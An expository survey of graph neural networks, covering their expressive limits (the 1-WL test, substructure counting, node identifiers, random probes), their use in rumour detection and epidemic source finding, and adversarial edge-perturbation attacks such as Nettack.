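Chen, Villar and colleagues (2020) made the limits of these networks more concrete in *Can Graph Neural Networks Count Substructures?* by asking which patterns a network can count. By their definition, a type of network can count a pattern if, for any two graphs that contain it a different number of times, some setting of the network's weights gives different outputs.

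Whether these networks can count a pattern depends on what qualifies as a copy. A copy is induced if the chosen nodes have all the pattern's edges between them and no others. A triangle contains a three-node path, for instance, but that path is not induced because the third edge is also present. Chen, Villar and colleagues proved that message-passing networks cannot count the induced copies of any connected pattern with three or more nodes. The only connected patterns with exactly three nodes are the triangle and the path, and the pair of graphs above is enough to prove the theorem for both.

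| | Two triangles | Six-node ring |
|---|---|---|
| Triangles | 2 | 0 |
| Induced three-node paths | 0 | 6 |
| All three-node paths | 6 | 6 |

For larger patterns, the proof builds a similar pair from two copies of the pattern. It chooses two nodes, u and v, that are not joined by an edge in the pattern. The first graph adds an edge between u and v within each copy, and the second connects u in each copy to v in the other. The second graph still contains two induced copies of the pattern. The first contains none, because each half has one edge too many and any other set of that many nodes spans both halves, so it is disconnected. But every node has neighbours of the same colours in both graphs, so the 1-WL test cannot distinguish them. If every pair of nodes in the pattern is joined by an edge, the first graph is the two copies unchanged, and the second replaces the edge between u and v in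 each copy with the two edges between copies. For the triangle, this turns the two triangles into the ring.

The two columns of the table agree in the bottom row because a three-node path is also a star with two leaves. Message-passing networks can count stars when the copies need not be induced, which here means that it doesn't matter whether the leaves are connected to each other. A node with d neighbours is the centre of d(d − 1)/2 stars with two leaves, so the network only has to find each node's degree, apply this formula and add up the results.

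These theorems describe the worst case and do not predict the average error. Chen, Villar and colleagues therefore trained networks to count triangles and three-leaf stars in random graphs. They divided the squared error by the variance of the true counts, so always guessing the mean would score about 1. On one of their two sets of graphs, the best of five runs of GIN, a network that sums over neighbours, scored 0.0002 for stars and 0.12 for triangles. The GCN scored 0.44 and 0.68. GIN's triangle estimates were far better than guessing the mean, presumably because random graphs with more edges also tend to have more triangles. The GCN's poor result on stars needs a different explanation, since message-passing networks in general can count stars.

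### Sums and averages

The 1-WL test sets an upper limit on which graphs these networks can tell apart, and a network that averages neighbours' features can fall short of it. Suppose one node has a red and a green neighbour, and another has two of each. The average is the same for both nodes, but the sum differs. According to Xu and colleagues, a mean captures the proportions of the neighbours' features, while a sum can capture exactly which features occur and how many times.

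Summing raw values is not enough, because neighbours with the values 1 and 3 have the same sum as two neighbours with the value 2. The network first has to encode the values suitably. If no node has more than nine neighbours and the three possible features are encoded as 1, 10 and 100, a sum of 203 can only come from three neighbours of the first kind and two of the third. Xu and colleagues proved that such an encoding exists whenever the possible features can be listed and the number of neighbours is bounded. Their graph isomorphism network (GIN) learns the encoding:

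h_v(new) = MLP( (1 + ε) h_v + Σ h_w ).

MLP is a small neural network with at least one hidden layer, the sum runs over the neighbours w of v, and ε keeps v's own value distinguishable from theirs. With enough layers, GIN can distinguish every pair of graphs that the 1-WL test distinguishes.

Xu and colleagues treated the GCN as a plain average, but its weights also depend on degrees. *Let's Agree to Degree* (Geerts, Mazowiecki and Pérez, 2020) analysed the real model and found that a GCN can be one round ahead of the 1-WL test, which needs its first round to discover the degrees. This does not help with the triangles and the ring, where all degrees are 2. The paper also showed that a GCN cannot reproduce the 1-WL test in general. If a single edge joins a red node and a blue node, the test keeps the two colours, but one GCN layer gives both nodes the average of red and blue, and no later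 layer can separate them. Geerts and colleagues proved that a learned parameter that balances a node's own value against its neighbours' values removes this obstacle. Kipf and Welling had suggested such a parameter themselves.

Xu and colleagues tested the difference on nine sets of graphs. On two sets from Reddit, they gave all nodes the same feature. Networks that take a plain average scored 50.0% with two classes and 20.0% with five, the same as guessing, while GIN scored 92.4% and 57.5%. These scores exaggerate the weakness of the actual GCN, which has some access to degrees. When they supplied degrees as features, an averaging network reached 71.2% and 41.3%, still well below GIN. On the four sets of molecules and proteins, where nodes have informative features, the averaging network closest to a GCN scored within four percentage points of GIN.

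### What the networks can state in logic

Graded modal logic gives a more readable description of what a network can detect. Each formula describes a node by its own properties and by the number of neighbours with some property, as in "this account is new and at least two of its neighbours are flagged". Formulas can be nested, as in "at least three neighbours each have a flagged neighbour". But a formula cannot express that two neighbours are connected to each other, because it cannot refer back to a particular node.

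*Logical Characterizations of GNNs with Mean Aggregation* (Schönherr and Lutz, 2025) matches three ways of combining neighbours to three logics. The match is exact if a different network is allowed for each graph size.

| Neighbours combined by | Logic | Typical statement |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | Graded modal logic | At least three neighbours are flagged |
| Mean | Ratio modal logic | At least 30% of neighbours are flagged |
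| Maximum | Modal logic | At least one neighbour is flagged |

For a fixed graph size, each row can express everything in the row below it and more. This order changes if one network must work for graphs of every size. In that case, averaging networks with continuous update functions and a simple threshold at the end cannot express even some statements that need only a maximum, such as "every neighbour has a flagged neighbour". One flagged neighbour among a million changes an average by a millionth, and a continuous function cannot turn every such tiny difference into a clear yes. Schönherr and Lutz consider these conditions realistic. Their results concern the plain mean, so they apply only approximately to the GCN's weighted mean.

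Wałęga and Cuenca Grau studied networks in which adding nodes, edges or labels never turns a "yes" into a "no". They proved that these networks can express exactly the formulas of graded modal logic that contain no negation, and that networks without negative weights are enough to express all of them. If such a network were used to flag accounts, a flagged account could not clear itself by adding connections, although removing connections might still work. However, the network could not use rules such as "has fewer than five followers" or "has no verified neighbour".

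A formula has to name three nodes at once to describe a triangle. Akbari, Souza and Garg (2026) recount in *The Logical Expressiveness of Topological Neural Networks* that the 1-WL test corresponds to a counting logic with only two variables, which is too few to describe a triangle. Tests that colour groups of k nodes correspond to k + 1 variables. Akbari and colleagues extend this correspondence to topological networks, which hold states for edges, faces and other groups as well as for nodes. The added power requires a lot of computation, since the running time of their test for pairs of such elements can grow with the sixth power of the number of elements.

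Ordinary graphs have the same problem on a smaller scale. A network that holds a state for every ordered triple of nodes can count triangles from the start, since each initial state can record which of the three possible edges exist. But on the Cora citation network, it would need about 20 billion states. *Counting Substructures with Higher-Order Graph Neural Networks* (Tahmasebi, Lim and Jegelka, 2020) presents a method that needs less computation on graphs with few edges. For each node, the network takes the surrounding part of the graph, removes the node itself, marks its neighbours, and repeats the procedure within this smaller graph. One repetition is enough to count triangles, because every edge between two marked neighbours forms a triangle with the removed node. With more repetitions, the network can count patterns of any chosen size, but the computation increases with the size of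 the pattern and the density of the graph.

### Node identifiers

Tahmasebi and colleagues attribute the whole limit to the inability to distinguish individual nodes. One remedy is to give each node a different number, so that a node in a triangle can receive its own number back after three steps. However, the numbers are arbitrary, while the answer should depend only on the graph.

Soeteman, Benedikt and colleagues (2026), in *How Expressive Are Graph Neural Networks in the Presence of Node Identifiers?*, studied which yes-or-no questions about a node a network can answer the same way however the nodes are numbered. Summing networks that may use any update function can answer every question that depends only on a node's surroundings up to some fixed distance, such as whether the node belongs to a triangle. The result is much weaker for continuous update functions, which are the kind ordinary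 neural networks compute.

For example, suppose a continuous network gives a positive output, meaning "yes", for a node in a triangle numbered 1, 2, 3. If the nodes of the six-node ring are numbered 1, 2, 3, 1 + δ, 2 + δ, 3 + δ in order, then as δ shrinks, each node receives almost the same numbers as its counterpart in the triangle. Its output approaches the same positive value, so for some small δ the answer on the ring is also "yes". Since the answer must not depend on the numbering, it is "yes" for every numbering of the ring, and the network fails to recognise triangles. Soeteman and colleagues proved that identifiers do not increase what continuous networks can recognise if every "yes" must be strictly positive and every "no" strictly negative.

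Random identifiers partly avoid this obstacle, because they seldom produce such nearly equal numbers and a network may be right for most draws. But the output then depends on the draw as well as the graph, unless it is averaged over many draws. Training also becomes harder, since the network has to learn to ignore which number each node happened to get. *Random Probing for Structural Self-Interactions in Graph Neural Networks* (Peltonen, Bilgi and Atasu, 2026) lists results for predicting a chemical property of molecules in the ZINC dataset. Random identifiers raised GIN's mean error from 0.209 to 0.279, while a different network that was given precomputed cycle counts had an error of 0.115.

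### Random probes that recover cycles

Peltonen and colleagues use random numbers more selectively. Each node v draws a value z_v, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The network passes these values along the edges for k steps, summing them without averaging, and each node then multiplies its total by its own original draw. Contributions from other nodes are equally likely to be positive or negative, so they cancel on average. A node's own contribution is multiplied by z_v², which is always 1. The average result is therefore the number of k-step walks that start and end at v. With k = 3, this is twice the number of triangles at v, because each triangle can be walked in two directions.

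For a corner a of a triangle with other corners b and c, the result after three steps is

2 + 3 z_a z_b + 3 z_a z_c,

which can be 8, 2 or −4 and has a mean of 2. On the six-node ring, only the random terms are present and the mean is 0. The method therefore separates the pair that the 1-WL test cannot, but one draw says little. After division by 2, the estimated number of triangles at a has a standard deviation of about 2.1, although the true number is 1. Averaging over r independent draws divides the variance by r, so 100 draws reduce the standard deviation to about 0.2.

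The method can also count cycles of four and five nodes if an extra step compares values between neighbours. Peltonen and colleagues built the method into a layer called DIAL and compared it with other networks on synthetic graphs. In the table, errors are normalised, N is the number of nodes, d is the average degree and r is the number of draws.

| Network | Error, triangles | Error, six-node cycles | Time per layer grows with |
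|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary message passing | 0.352 | 0.156 | N × d |
| DIAL | 0.004 | 0.035 | r × N × d |
| PPGN, with a state for every pair of nodes | 0.0003 | 0.007 | N³ |

DIAL removes most of the error without the steep growth in computation, although PPGN is still more accurate. On ZINC, DIAL's best version had an error of 0.066, much lower than with random identifiers and about the same as the best competing method.

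### Distinctive features and coordinated accounts

All of these failures require nodes that look alike. If the six nodes of each graph had six different features, a single round of the 1-WL test would record which nodes are neighbours and so tell the triangles from the ring. Xu and colleagues remark, without proof, that averaging is as powerful as summing when features are diverse and rarely repeat. They suggest this is one reason averaging works well for classifying documents, whose word counts are nearly unique. Chen, Villar and colleagues acknowledge that the 1-WL test separates almost all pairs of graphs even without rich features. According to *Attacking Graph Neural Networks with Bit Flips* (2023), it can also distinguish most graphs in common benchmark datasets. Low accuracy on such datasets is therefore weak evidence that a network has reached the 1-WL limit.

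Still, telling two graphs apart is easier than counting their triangles. Distinctive node features act as identifiers, and a network that relies on them may learn facts about particular nodes instead of a rule that applies to new ones.

Triangles matter to someone looking for coordinated accounts, because accounts under common control may follow or pay one another, forming a dense group with many triangles. In a group of 21 accounts that are all connected to each other, each account has 20 neighbours and belongs to 190 triangles. In a market where each of 20 buyers trades with each of 20 sellers, every account also has 20 neighbours, but there are no triangles. If all accounts have the same features, every message-passing network gives the same output for every account in both groups. In practice, features usually differ, but accounts created from one template are likely to have similar features,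 and information about triangles would be most useful for telling such accounts apart from others.

Some patterns relevant to money laundering are also hard to recognise with ordinary message passing. In a scatter-gather pattern, one account sends money to several others, which pass it on to a single destination. Peltonen and colleagues tested how well methods detect this pattern in synthetic directed graphs. DIAL had an F1 of 0.79, against 0.71 for an earlier method based on random draws. For groups in which every sender pays every receiver, the scores were closer, at 0.66 and 0.63. The comparison included no ordinary message-passing network, and nobody was trying to evade detection, so it does not show whether networks built to count patterns are harder to attack. A simpler option is to count patterns such as triangles in advance and supply the counts as node features. This works with any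 network, including a GCN, but only for the patterns the designer chose to count.

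## How do these limits affect tasks about how something spreads?

A propagation-based task involves drawing a conclusion about how something, such as a rumour or an infection, moves through a network. Researchers have applied graph networks to three such tasks: judging a rumour from its replies and shares, predicting how far a post will spread, and finding where a spread began.

### What each task requires

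Rumour detection is a form of graph classification. The graph is a tree with the source post at its root, and each edge joins a reply or share to the post it responds to. Some benchmarks have two labels and others four: non-rumour, true rumour, false rumour and unverified rumour. *Towards Propagation Uncertainty* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier findings that rumours spread farther, faster, deeper and more broadly than the truth, so the tree's depth, branching and timing could all help detect them. The direction of the edges matters too, because a reply's meaning depends on the post it answers. As Cui and Jia (2025) explain in *Propagation Tree Is Not Deep*, someone who denies a denial in effect supports the source post. *Enhancing Rumor Detection Methods with Propagation Structure Infused Language Model* (2025) trains a language model to predict which post is the root, which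 posts share a branch, and which post is the parent of another.

An ordinary GCN represents these properties poorly. With two layers, a reply four levels down receives nothing from the source post. Each edge has the same weight in both directions, so the network treats a post's parent like one of its replies. Timing is missing because the tree does not contain it. *Rumor Detection with Self-supervised Learning on Texts and Social Graph* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) notes that all replies to the same post count equally regardless of when they arrived. Adding each reply's time as a node feature would address this without changing the network.

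*Predicting Viral Rumors and Vulnerable Users with Graph-based Neural Multi-task Learning* (Zhang and Gao, 2024) uses the first part of a post's spread to predict the base-2 logarithm of the number of users it finally reaches, so an error of 1 means the prediction is off by a factor of two. The prediction depends on how many people have responded so far and how quickly, but averaging over nodes obscures the number of responses. Suppose a post has only direct replies and every node has the value 1. After one GCN layer without learned weights, the average over all nodes is 0.85 for 10 replies, 0.63 for 100 and 0.54 for 1,000. The degree weights preserve some information about size, but the differences shrink as the tree grows. Summing the node values instead of averaging them, or supplying the number of replies as a feature, avoids the problem.

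In source finding, the model receives a contact network and a snapshot of who is infected, and it ranks the nodes by how likely each is to be the source. According to *Graph Neural Networks for Source Detection* (Sterchi, Brack and Hilfiker, 2025), the reason to use graph networks is that a source should have many infected nodes close by and a lower density of them farther out. Checking for this pattern means comparing nodes at different distances, as does the two-hop difference that no single GCN can represent on every graph. That theoretical limit matters less here because most methods train and test on one known network. A more basic obstacle is that different sources can produce the same snapshot. *PDSL* (Wang, Chai and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two different pairs of sources. No model can distinguish such cases using the snapshot alone.

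### Reply trees and the 1-WL test

The 1-WL test can distinguish any two trees that are not isomorphic. It cannot tell two triangles from a six-node ring, but reply trees contain no triangles or rings. If information passes only from replies to the posts they answer, then after one round the colour of a post records how many direct replies it has. After two rounds, it also records how many replies each of those has. After as many rounds as there are levels of replies, the colour of the root describes the whole tree. A message-passing network with enough layers and a suitable sum over neighbours can therefore distinguish any two non-isomorphic reply trees.

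A GCN can still fail because it has too few layers or because it averages. Averaging is a particular problem when most replies answer the source post directly, since two layers then mix each reply with all the others. Consider a source post with 35 direct replies, about the average in the Twitter15 dataset, and no replies to those replies. After two GCN layers without learned weights, each reply's value is a weighted sum in which its own original value has a weight of 0.26, the source post's has 0.06, and those of the other 34 replies have a combined 0.47.

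### Bi-GCN

*Rumor Detection on Social Media with Bi-Directional Graph Convolutional Networks* (Bian, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) introduced GCNs to rumour detection with a model called Bi-GCN, which works in four steps.

1. Make two directed copies of the tree, one with edges from each post to its replies and one with edges from each reply to the post it answers. During training, remove a random 20% of the edges in each pass to reduce overfitting.
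2. Run a separate two-layer GCN on each copy. The node features describe each post's use of 5,000 words.
3. After each layer, append the source post's values from the previous layer to the values of every node.
4. Average the node values in each copy, join the two averages, and classify the result.

The directed edges separate parents from replies and also stop replies from mixing with each other. In the top-down copy of the example above, a direct reply's own value has a weight of 0.25 after two layers, the source post's value has 1.06, and the other replies' values have 0. Appending the source post's values works around the depth limit, because even a reply six levels down receives them, but that reply still receives nothing from any other post three or more levels above it. Bi-GCN also has no information about timing, and the average in step 4 obscures the number of replies.

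In 2020, Bi-GCN reached 96.1% accuracy on Weibo, 88.6% on Twitter15 and 88.0% on Twitter16, while the best older method in the comparison on each dataset reached 91.6%, 75.0% and 73.7%. Using both directions accounts for little of this lead. Bian and colleagues also tested undirected and one-way versions, with and without the appended source post, and even the worst of these beat the older methods by a wide margin. Appending the source post improved every version.

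Later benchmark tests confirm that edge direction adds little accuracy, even though an undirected GCN cannot tell a reply from its parent by the edge alone. Cui and Jia compared Bi-GCN with an undirected GCN that also had the source post appended. Bi-GCN was better by 0.2 to 0.5 percentage points on four datasets, less than the variation across ten random splits of the data. On Twitter16, Gao and colleagues measured 88.6% accuracy for Bi-GCN and 88.0% for an ordinary two-layer GCN.

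### How deep are real reply trees?

Gao and colleagues found that their GCN-based detector worked best with two layers. They suggest that longer connections are rare, because almost 65% of nodes are directly below the root. This figure covers Weibo and a Twitter dataset of 818 events, the same size as Twitter16, but not PHEME, their third dataset. Cui and Jia's counts are consistent with it and cover other datasets, including UWeibo and UTwitter, two unlabelled collections with more than 200,000 claims each.

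| Dataset | Average replies per claim | Direct replies | Second level | Deeper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weibo | 804 | 65% | 21% | 14% |
| DRWeibo | 62 | 78% | 18% | 4% |
| Twitter15 | 50 | 71% | 12% | 17% |
| Twitter16 | 49 | 64% | 12% | 23% |
| UWeibo | 51 | 72% | 20% | 8% |
| UTwitter | 83 | 59% | 26% | 15% |

In the four labelled datasets, only 6% to 11% of direct replies receive any reply themselves. Cui and Jia attribute this to users' habits and to platforms that sort comments by popularity. But some trees are deeper. *TRGCN* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows one from Twitter15 in which posts at the fifth level still attract many responses.

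Two layers are enough to connect the source post with at least three-quarters of the replies in every dataset. The effect of adding more layers varies by dataset. On the Twitter data, Gao and colleagues measured accuracies of 86.0% with one layer, 90.5% with two, 87.9% with three and 85.8% with four. The drop from two to three layers equals about 21 of the 818 events. On Weibo, all four accuracies were between 95.5% and 96.2%.

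Cui and Jia (2026), in *Avoiding Over-smoothing in Social Media Rumor Detection with Pre-trained Propagation Tree Transformer*, found that accuracy was highest with three layers on the two Weibo datasets and two layers on the Twitter datasets, and fell when more were added. They attribute the drop to over-smoothing, and the shape of the trees makes this plausible. If a source post has k direct replies and no deeper ones, k − 1 of the k + 1 eigenvalues of S are exactly 1/2. The corresponding patterns are differences among the direct replies, so each layer halves these differences, and four layers reduce them to 1/16 of their original size.

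But lower accuracy in deeper networks is weak evidence for this explanation, because deep GCNs are also hard to train. Rumour detectors average over all nodes at the end, so making nodes alike should do less damage than if each node needed its own label. Losing track of which post each reply answers is probably more serious, because the detector then can't tell a reply that disputes a denial from one that disputes the rumour itself.

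Most direct replies seem to matter little to the classification. When Cui and Jia removed growing shares of the direct replies that nobody had answered, Bi-GCN's accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly. This suggests the useful information is in the source post and the conversations. The experiment does not measure how much the unanswered replies harm an ordinary GCN, because Bi-GCN's top-down half already keeps replies from mixing.

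### Do transformers do better?

A transformer lets each post draw directly on every other post, so the distance between posts no longer limits it. The 2026 model by Cui and Jia, P2T3, splits the tree into conversations, each running from a direct reply to the source post down to a final reply. It then labels each post with its conversation, depth and type. The model first trains on the large unlabelled collections to match source posts with their direct replies, then learns from labelled rumours. The table gives accuracy in percent, with and without this pre-training.

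| Model | Weibo | Weibo, pre-trained | DRWeibo | DRWeibo, pre-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 93.1 | 93.9 | 84.9 | 85.1 |
| Bi-GCN | 94.2 | 94.0 | 86.6 | 87.1 |
| RAGCL | 96.0 | 96.2 | 89.6 | 90.1 |
| P2T3 | 95.8 | 97.3 | 89.8 | 91.2 |

Without pre-training, P2T3 is 2.7 points better than the GCN on Weibo and 4.9 points better on DRWeibo. But RAGCL, Cui and Jia's earlier model, has about the same accuracy as P2T3 and uses a GCN, so these gains are not clear evidence that longer reach helps. RAGCL differs from the plain GCN mainly in training. It creates two altered copies of each tree by removing or masking mostly unimportant posts and edges, and learns to represent both copies similarly. On these datasets, training a GCN better can therefore achieve as much as replacing it with a transformer. The transformer does benefit more from pre-training, gaining about 1.5 points, while the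 GCN-based models gain at most 0.8.

A transformer has direct access to every post, but it also needs information about the tree to outperform a network that has the edges built in. Two older transformers scored 91.5% and 92.1% on Weibo, below the ordinary GCN. P2T3 fell to 92.1% when Cui and Jia removed the labels for conversation, depth and type.

TRGCN, the model by Yan and colleagues, places a transformer between GCN layers and marks each post's depth. It reached 89.4% on Twitter15 and 90.1% on Twitter16, beating a version with only the GCN part. These scores are 0.8 and 2.1 points above Bi-GCN's results from 2020, but the comparison did not include Bi-GCN, and the data splits may differ. Some of the comparison models may also be unreliable, since a TRGCN variant with text features from the language model BERT scored only 33.3% on Twitter15, where guessing among the four classes would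 give about 25%.

### Finding the source

The GCN's limits affect source finding much more. Sterchi and colleagues simulated epidemics on contact networks, with 500 outbreaks from each node for training and validation and 100 more for testing. They compared several neural networks, including two five-layer GCNs, one ordinary and one with skip connections and batch normalisation.

Skip connections make the second GCN a multi-hop model by carrying each node's own value forward unaveraged. The final output can then contain separate contributions from distances of zero to five steps, which are needed to compare nearby and distant infections. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the true source was among the five highest-ranked nodes. The "snapshot network" is an ordinary neural network that receives the states of all nodes at once but no edges.

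| Contact network | Average neighbours | Random infected node | Ordinary GCN | GCN with skip connections | Snapshot network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iceland | 3.0 | 26.5 | 55.9 | 58.0 | 53.1 |
| Karate | 4.5 | 39.4 | 68.7 | 72.9 | 67.9 |
| Dolphin | 5.1 | 33.1 | 57.8 | 60.3 | 55.9 |
| Workplace | 16.4 | 38.1 | 45.0 | 55.6 | 51.3 |
| Fraternity | 33.3 | 42.1 | 26.2 | 57.1 | 54.0 |

The ordinary GCN is two to four points behind on the three sparse networks, and 11 and 31 points behind on the two dense ones. On Fraternity, one of the dense networks, it does worse than choosing infected nodes at random. Sterchi and colleagues report that training was unstable on the dense networks and consider the GCN's design the likely cause. Over-smoothing would fit this pattern. Each member of the fraternity has contact with more than half of the others, so five rounds of averaging leave little difference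 between the members.

However, the comparison changes skip connections and normalisation together, so it does not show which one helps. Averaging also does not necessarily make a network fail. IGCN, another network in the study, averages over neighbours in every layer but learns different weights for different combinations of states, such as a recovered node next to an infected one. It reached 56.2% on Fraternity.

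The snapshot network has a fixed input for every node, so neither distance nor the 1-WL limit restricts it. Yet it did worse than the GCN with skip connections on all five networks. Knowing the edges was more useful than direct access to every node, at least with this amount of training data. All of these results assume that the training simulations match the real process. Sterchi and colleagues criticise earlier papers for calling such methods independent of the spreading model, because training on simulated outbreaks builds assumptions about that model into the network.

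### Predicting the spread

The evidence on spread prediction is less direct. Zhang and Gao turn early replies and shares into an undirected graph of users. Their model combines GraphSAGE, a message-passing network, with a pooling method that groups users into learned communities. The pooling gives the model a summary of each community, including users many steps apart. Each post's features also include its timing, which a reply tree alone lacks.

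On Weibo, Zhang and Gao's model predicted the final number of users with a mean squared error 23.9% lower than that of the best competing method. But they changed several things at once. Their model also learns a profile of each user, relates users to the content of posts, and trains jointly to detect rumours and to estimate how prone each user is to spreading them. The lower error is therefore evidence for the whole combination, and longer reach could account for only a small part of it.

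## How does changing a few edges change a prediction?

A GCN computes each node's output from the node and its neighbours, so someone who adds or removes edges can change a prediction without altering the node's own features. The number of edges this takes depends on how many neighbours the node already has and how closely those neighbours agree.

### A toy example

Suppose a fraud detector gives every account a score and flags an account if the plain average of its score and its neighbours' scores is positive. The target account scores 0, and its existing neighbours all score +1. To escape the flag, the target connects to accounts that score −1.

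| Added neighbours | Average with two existing neighbours | Average with twenty existing neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.86 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.78 |
| 3 | −0.17 | 0.71 |
| 20 | −0.78 | 0 |
| 21 | −0.79 | −0.02 |

With d existing and k added neighbours, the average is (d − k)/(d + 1 + k), which is negative only when k is larger than d. Making the average negative therefore takes three new edges for the account with two neighbours and 21 for the account with twenty.

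A well-connected node is harder to flip because the attacker has more neighbours to outweigh and each new one makes up a smaller share of the average. The first added edge lowers the result by 0.42 for the account with two neighbours but by only 0.09 for the account with twenty. This protects the node if the attacker can make only a fixed number of changes, but not if the number allowed grows with the node's degree. Flipping the first account takes three added edges, or 150% of its degree, while flipping the second takes 21, or 105%. The protection also depends on the existing neighbours agreeing. If eleven of the twenty score +1 and nine score −1, three added edges are enough to flip the second account.

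Removing a neighbour that scores +1 lowers the total by as much as adding one that scores −1. But removals alone cannot make this target's average negative, because once all its neighbours are gone, only its own score of 0 remains. Scores in a real network can take other values, and a single new neighbour scoring −3 would flip the prediction for the account with two neighbours.

Experiments show the same effect of degree as the toy example. In *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026) tested seven attacks on undefended networks, allowing one to five edge changes regardless of the target's degree. The misclassification rate was only 5% to 28% for the best-connected targets, while nodes with few neighbours remained vulnerable.

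### The attacker's problem

Formally, the attacker looks for a changed adjacency matrix A′ that solves

maximise Loss(f_θ(A′, X)), with at most Δ changed edges.

Here f is the network, θ its learned weights, X the node features and Δ the budget. A targeted attack tries to make the model misclassify chosen nodes. Its loss is usually based on the classification margin, the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. The model misclassifies a node when this margin falls below zero. An untargeted, or global, attack tries to cause as many errors as possible across the graph with one shared budget.

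The choice of loss affects how well a global attack uses its budget. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, keeps rising as a wrong prediction becomes more confident, so an attack that maximises it wastes many changes on nodes the model already misclassifies. In *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale*, Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues (2021) instead used losses that favour nodes close to the decision boundary, and found this could double an attack's strength.

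In an evasion attack, the attacker changes the graph after training, so the weights θ stay fixed. In a poisoning attack, the model trains on the changed graph, so θ depends on A′. The attacker then has to solve a nested problem, because evaluating a candidate graph requires predicting the weights that training on it would produce. In citation networks like Cora, the nodes to be classified are already part of the training graph, so an attacker who changes their edges before training also changes the training data.

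Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has the model's weights and all the data. A grey-box attacker has the graph and the training labels but not the model, and trains a substitute, called a surrogate, on them. A black-box attacker has neither the weights nor the training labels, but may be able to query the model. For example, in *Attacking Graph Convolutional Networks via Rewiring* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2019), the attacker sees only the label the model assigns to each altered graph. This attack on whole-graph classification learns by trial and error, with a reward for changing the label and a small penalty for every step.

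The problem also limits which changes the attacker can make. A direct attack changes the target's own edges, while an influencer attack changes only the edges or features of other nodes. Suppose the toy detector averages twice, and the target's two neighbours have no other connections. Three new nodes scoring −1 are still enough if the attacker attaches them to the target. If the attacker can attach them only to the two neighbours, it takes six, three on each. If only one neighbour is available, no number of such nodes is enough, because that neighbour's average can never fall below −1 and the target's result therefore stays above 1/18.

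Ma and colleagues allow only rewiring, which replaces one of a node's edges with an edge to a node two steps away, so the total number of edges stays constant. In node injection, the attacker adds new nodes and chooses their connections, as when someone registers fake accounts. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs* (2020) describes one such poisoning method, NIPA, which starts with isolated fake nodes and uses reinforcement learning to choose their edges and labels one at a time. The GCN's degree weights give injected nodes more influence when they have few edges. A fake node whose only edge leads to the target counts five times as much as a new neighbour with 49 edges, because the weights are proportional to 1/√2 and 1/√50.

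### Nettack

The first study of such attacks on graph networks with node features was by Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*. Their method, Nettack, is a targeted grey-box attack. It replaces the two-layer GCN with a linear stand-in whose class scores are

S²XW,

where S is the GCN's averaging matrix, as before, and W holds the learned weights. Once W is fixed, XW is a table of class scores for each node, and the target's output is a weighted sum of these scores over its two-hop neighbourhood. Changing an edge changes only the weights in this sum.

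The attack has four steps.

1. Train the stand-in on the original graph.
2. List the edge changes that the attacker may make and that keep the degree distribution plausible.
3. For each one, calculate how far the best wrong class would then lead the original class at the target.
4. Make the change with the highest result and return to step 2 until the budget is used up.

Nettack can also change features, but changing edges had a stronger effect. A formula updates each entry of S² after an edge change without recomputing the matrix, so step 3 gives the exact effect on the stand-in. The search is greedy, meaning it takes the best single change each time without planning ahead. The part of Cora-ML (a version of Cora) that Zügner and colleagues used has 2,810 nodes. A direct attack with five changes on this graph has about 10¹⁵ possible combinations, but the greedy search scores only about 14,000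 single changes.

The plausibility test in step 2 assumes that node degrees follow a power law, in which the number of nodes falls steadily as degree rises. It fits one law to the degrees of the original and changed graphs together, then a separate law to each. If the separate laws fit noticeably better, Nettack rejects the change. The threshold is so strict that the test would find a difference 95% of the time even between two samples drawn from the same law. But the test uses only degrees, so an edge can pass even if it joins two nodes with nothing in common.

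Zügner and colleagues allowed each target two more changes than it had neighbours, then trained three kinds of model on the changed graph. The table gives the percentage of targets on Cora-ML that each model still classified correctly. Column Network is another message-passing network, and DeepWalk learns from random walks along the edges without using node features.

| Attack | GCN | Column Network | DeepWalk |
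|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 84 | 82 |
| Random edges to nodes of other classes | 61 | 52 | 46 |
| Nettack, through five neighbours | 67 | 68 | 59 |
| Nettack, direct | 1 | 17 | 2 |

The attacker does not need access to the whole graph. A direct attack with Nettack still had a significant effect using only the 10% of the graph closest to the target, while an influencer attack needed about 75%.

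Degree seemed to matter little in these experiments. After the attack, the model correctly classified 0.3% of targets with one to five neighbours and 5% of those with more than 100. The large budget explains much of this, since Nettack was allowed d + 2 changes for a target with d neighbours, and d + 1 are always enough in the toy example. These results show that the attack works when new neighbours can outnumber old ones, but they are weaker evidence about small budgets. In the benchmark by Ngo and colleagues, where targets were chosen differently, the established attacks flipped between 23% and 36% of GCN predictions on three citation networks by changing a single edge.

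### Why discrete edges make the search hard

Attacks on image classifiers usually use the gradient, the slope of the loss with respect to each pixel, to change every pixel slightly. An edge either exists or does not, so an attacker cannot make the small changes whose effect the gradient measures.

In the toy example, the slope overestimates the effect of adding two edges. If a new edge to a node scoring −1 could have any weight w, the average for the target with two neighbours would be (2 − w)/(3 + w). Extrapolating from the slope at w = 0, which is −0.56, gives a drop from 0.67 to −0.44 after two full edges, enough to flip the prediction. The score actually drops only to 0, because each new edge also increases the number the model divides by.

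Nonlinear functions can make gradients an even less reliable guide for the attack. *Adversarial Examples on Graph Data* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a function that replaces negative numbers with 0. Its output rises by 1 between x = 0 and x = 1, but software computes its gradient at 0 as 0. The paper instead uses integrated gradients, which average the slope at many points between "no edge" and "edge". This captures the rise, but the method changes all entries of the adjacency matrix together, so the result for one edge only approximates the effect of changing that edge alone.

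Rounding can also erase an attack's progress. Suppose one gradient step raises an absent edge from 0 to 0.2. If the attack rounds back to 0 or 1 after every step, the edge returns to 0, as *Attack by Unlearning* (2026) points out. The method in that paper accumulates small steps and rounds only at the end.

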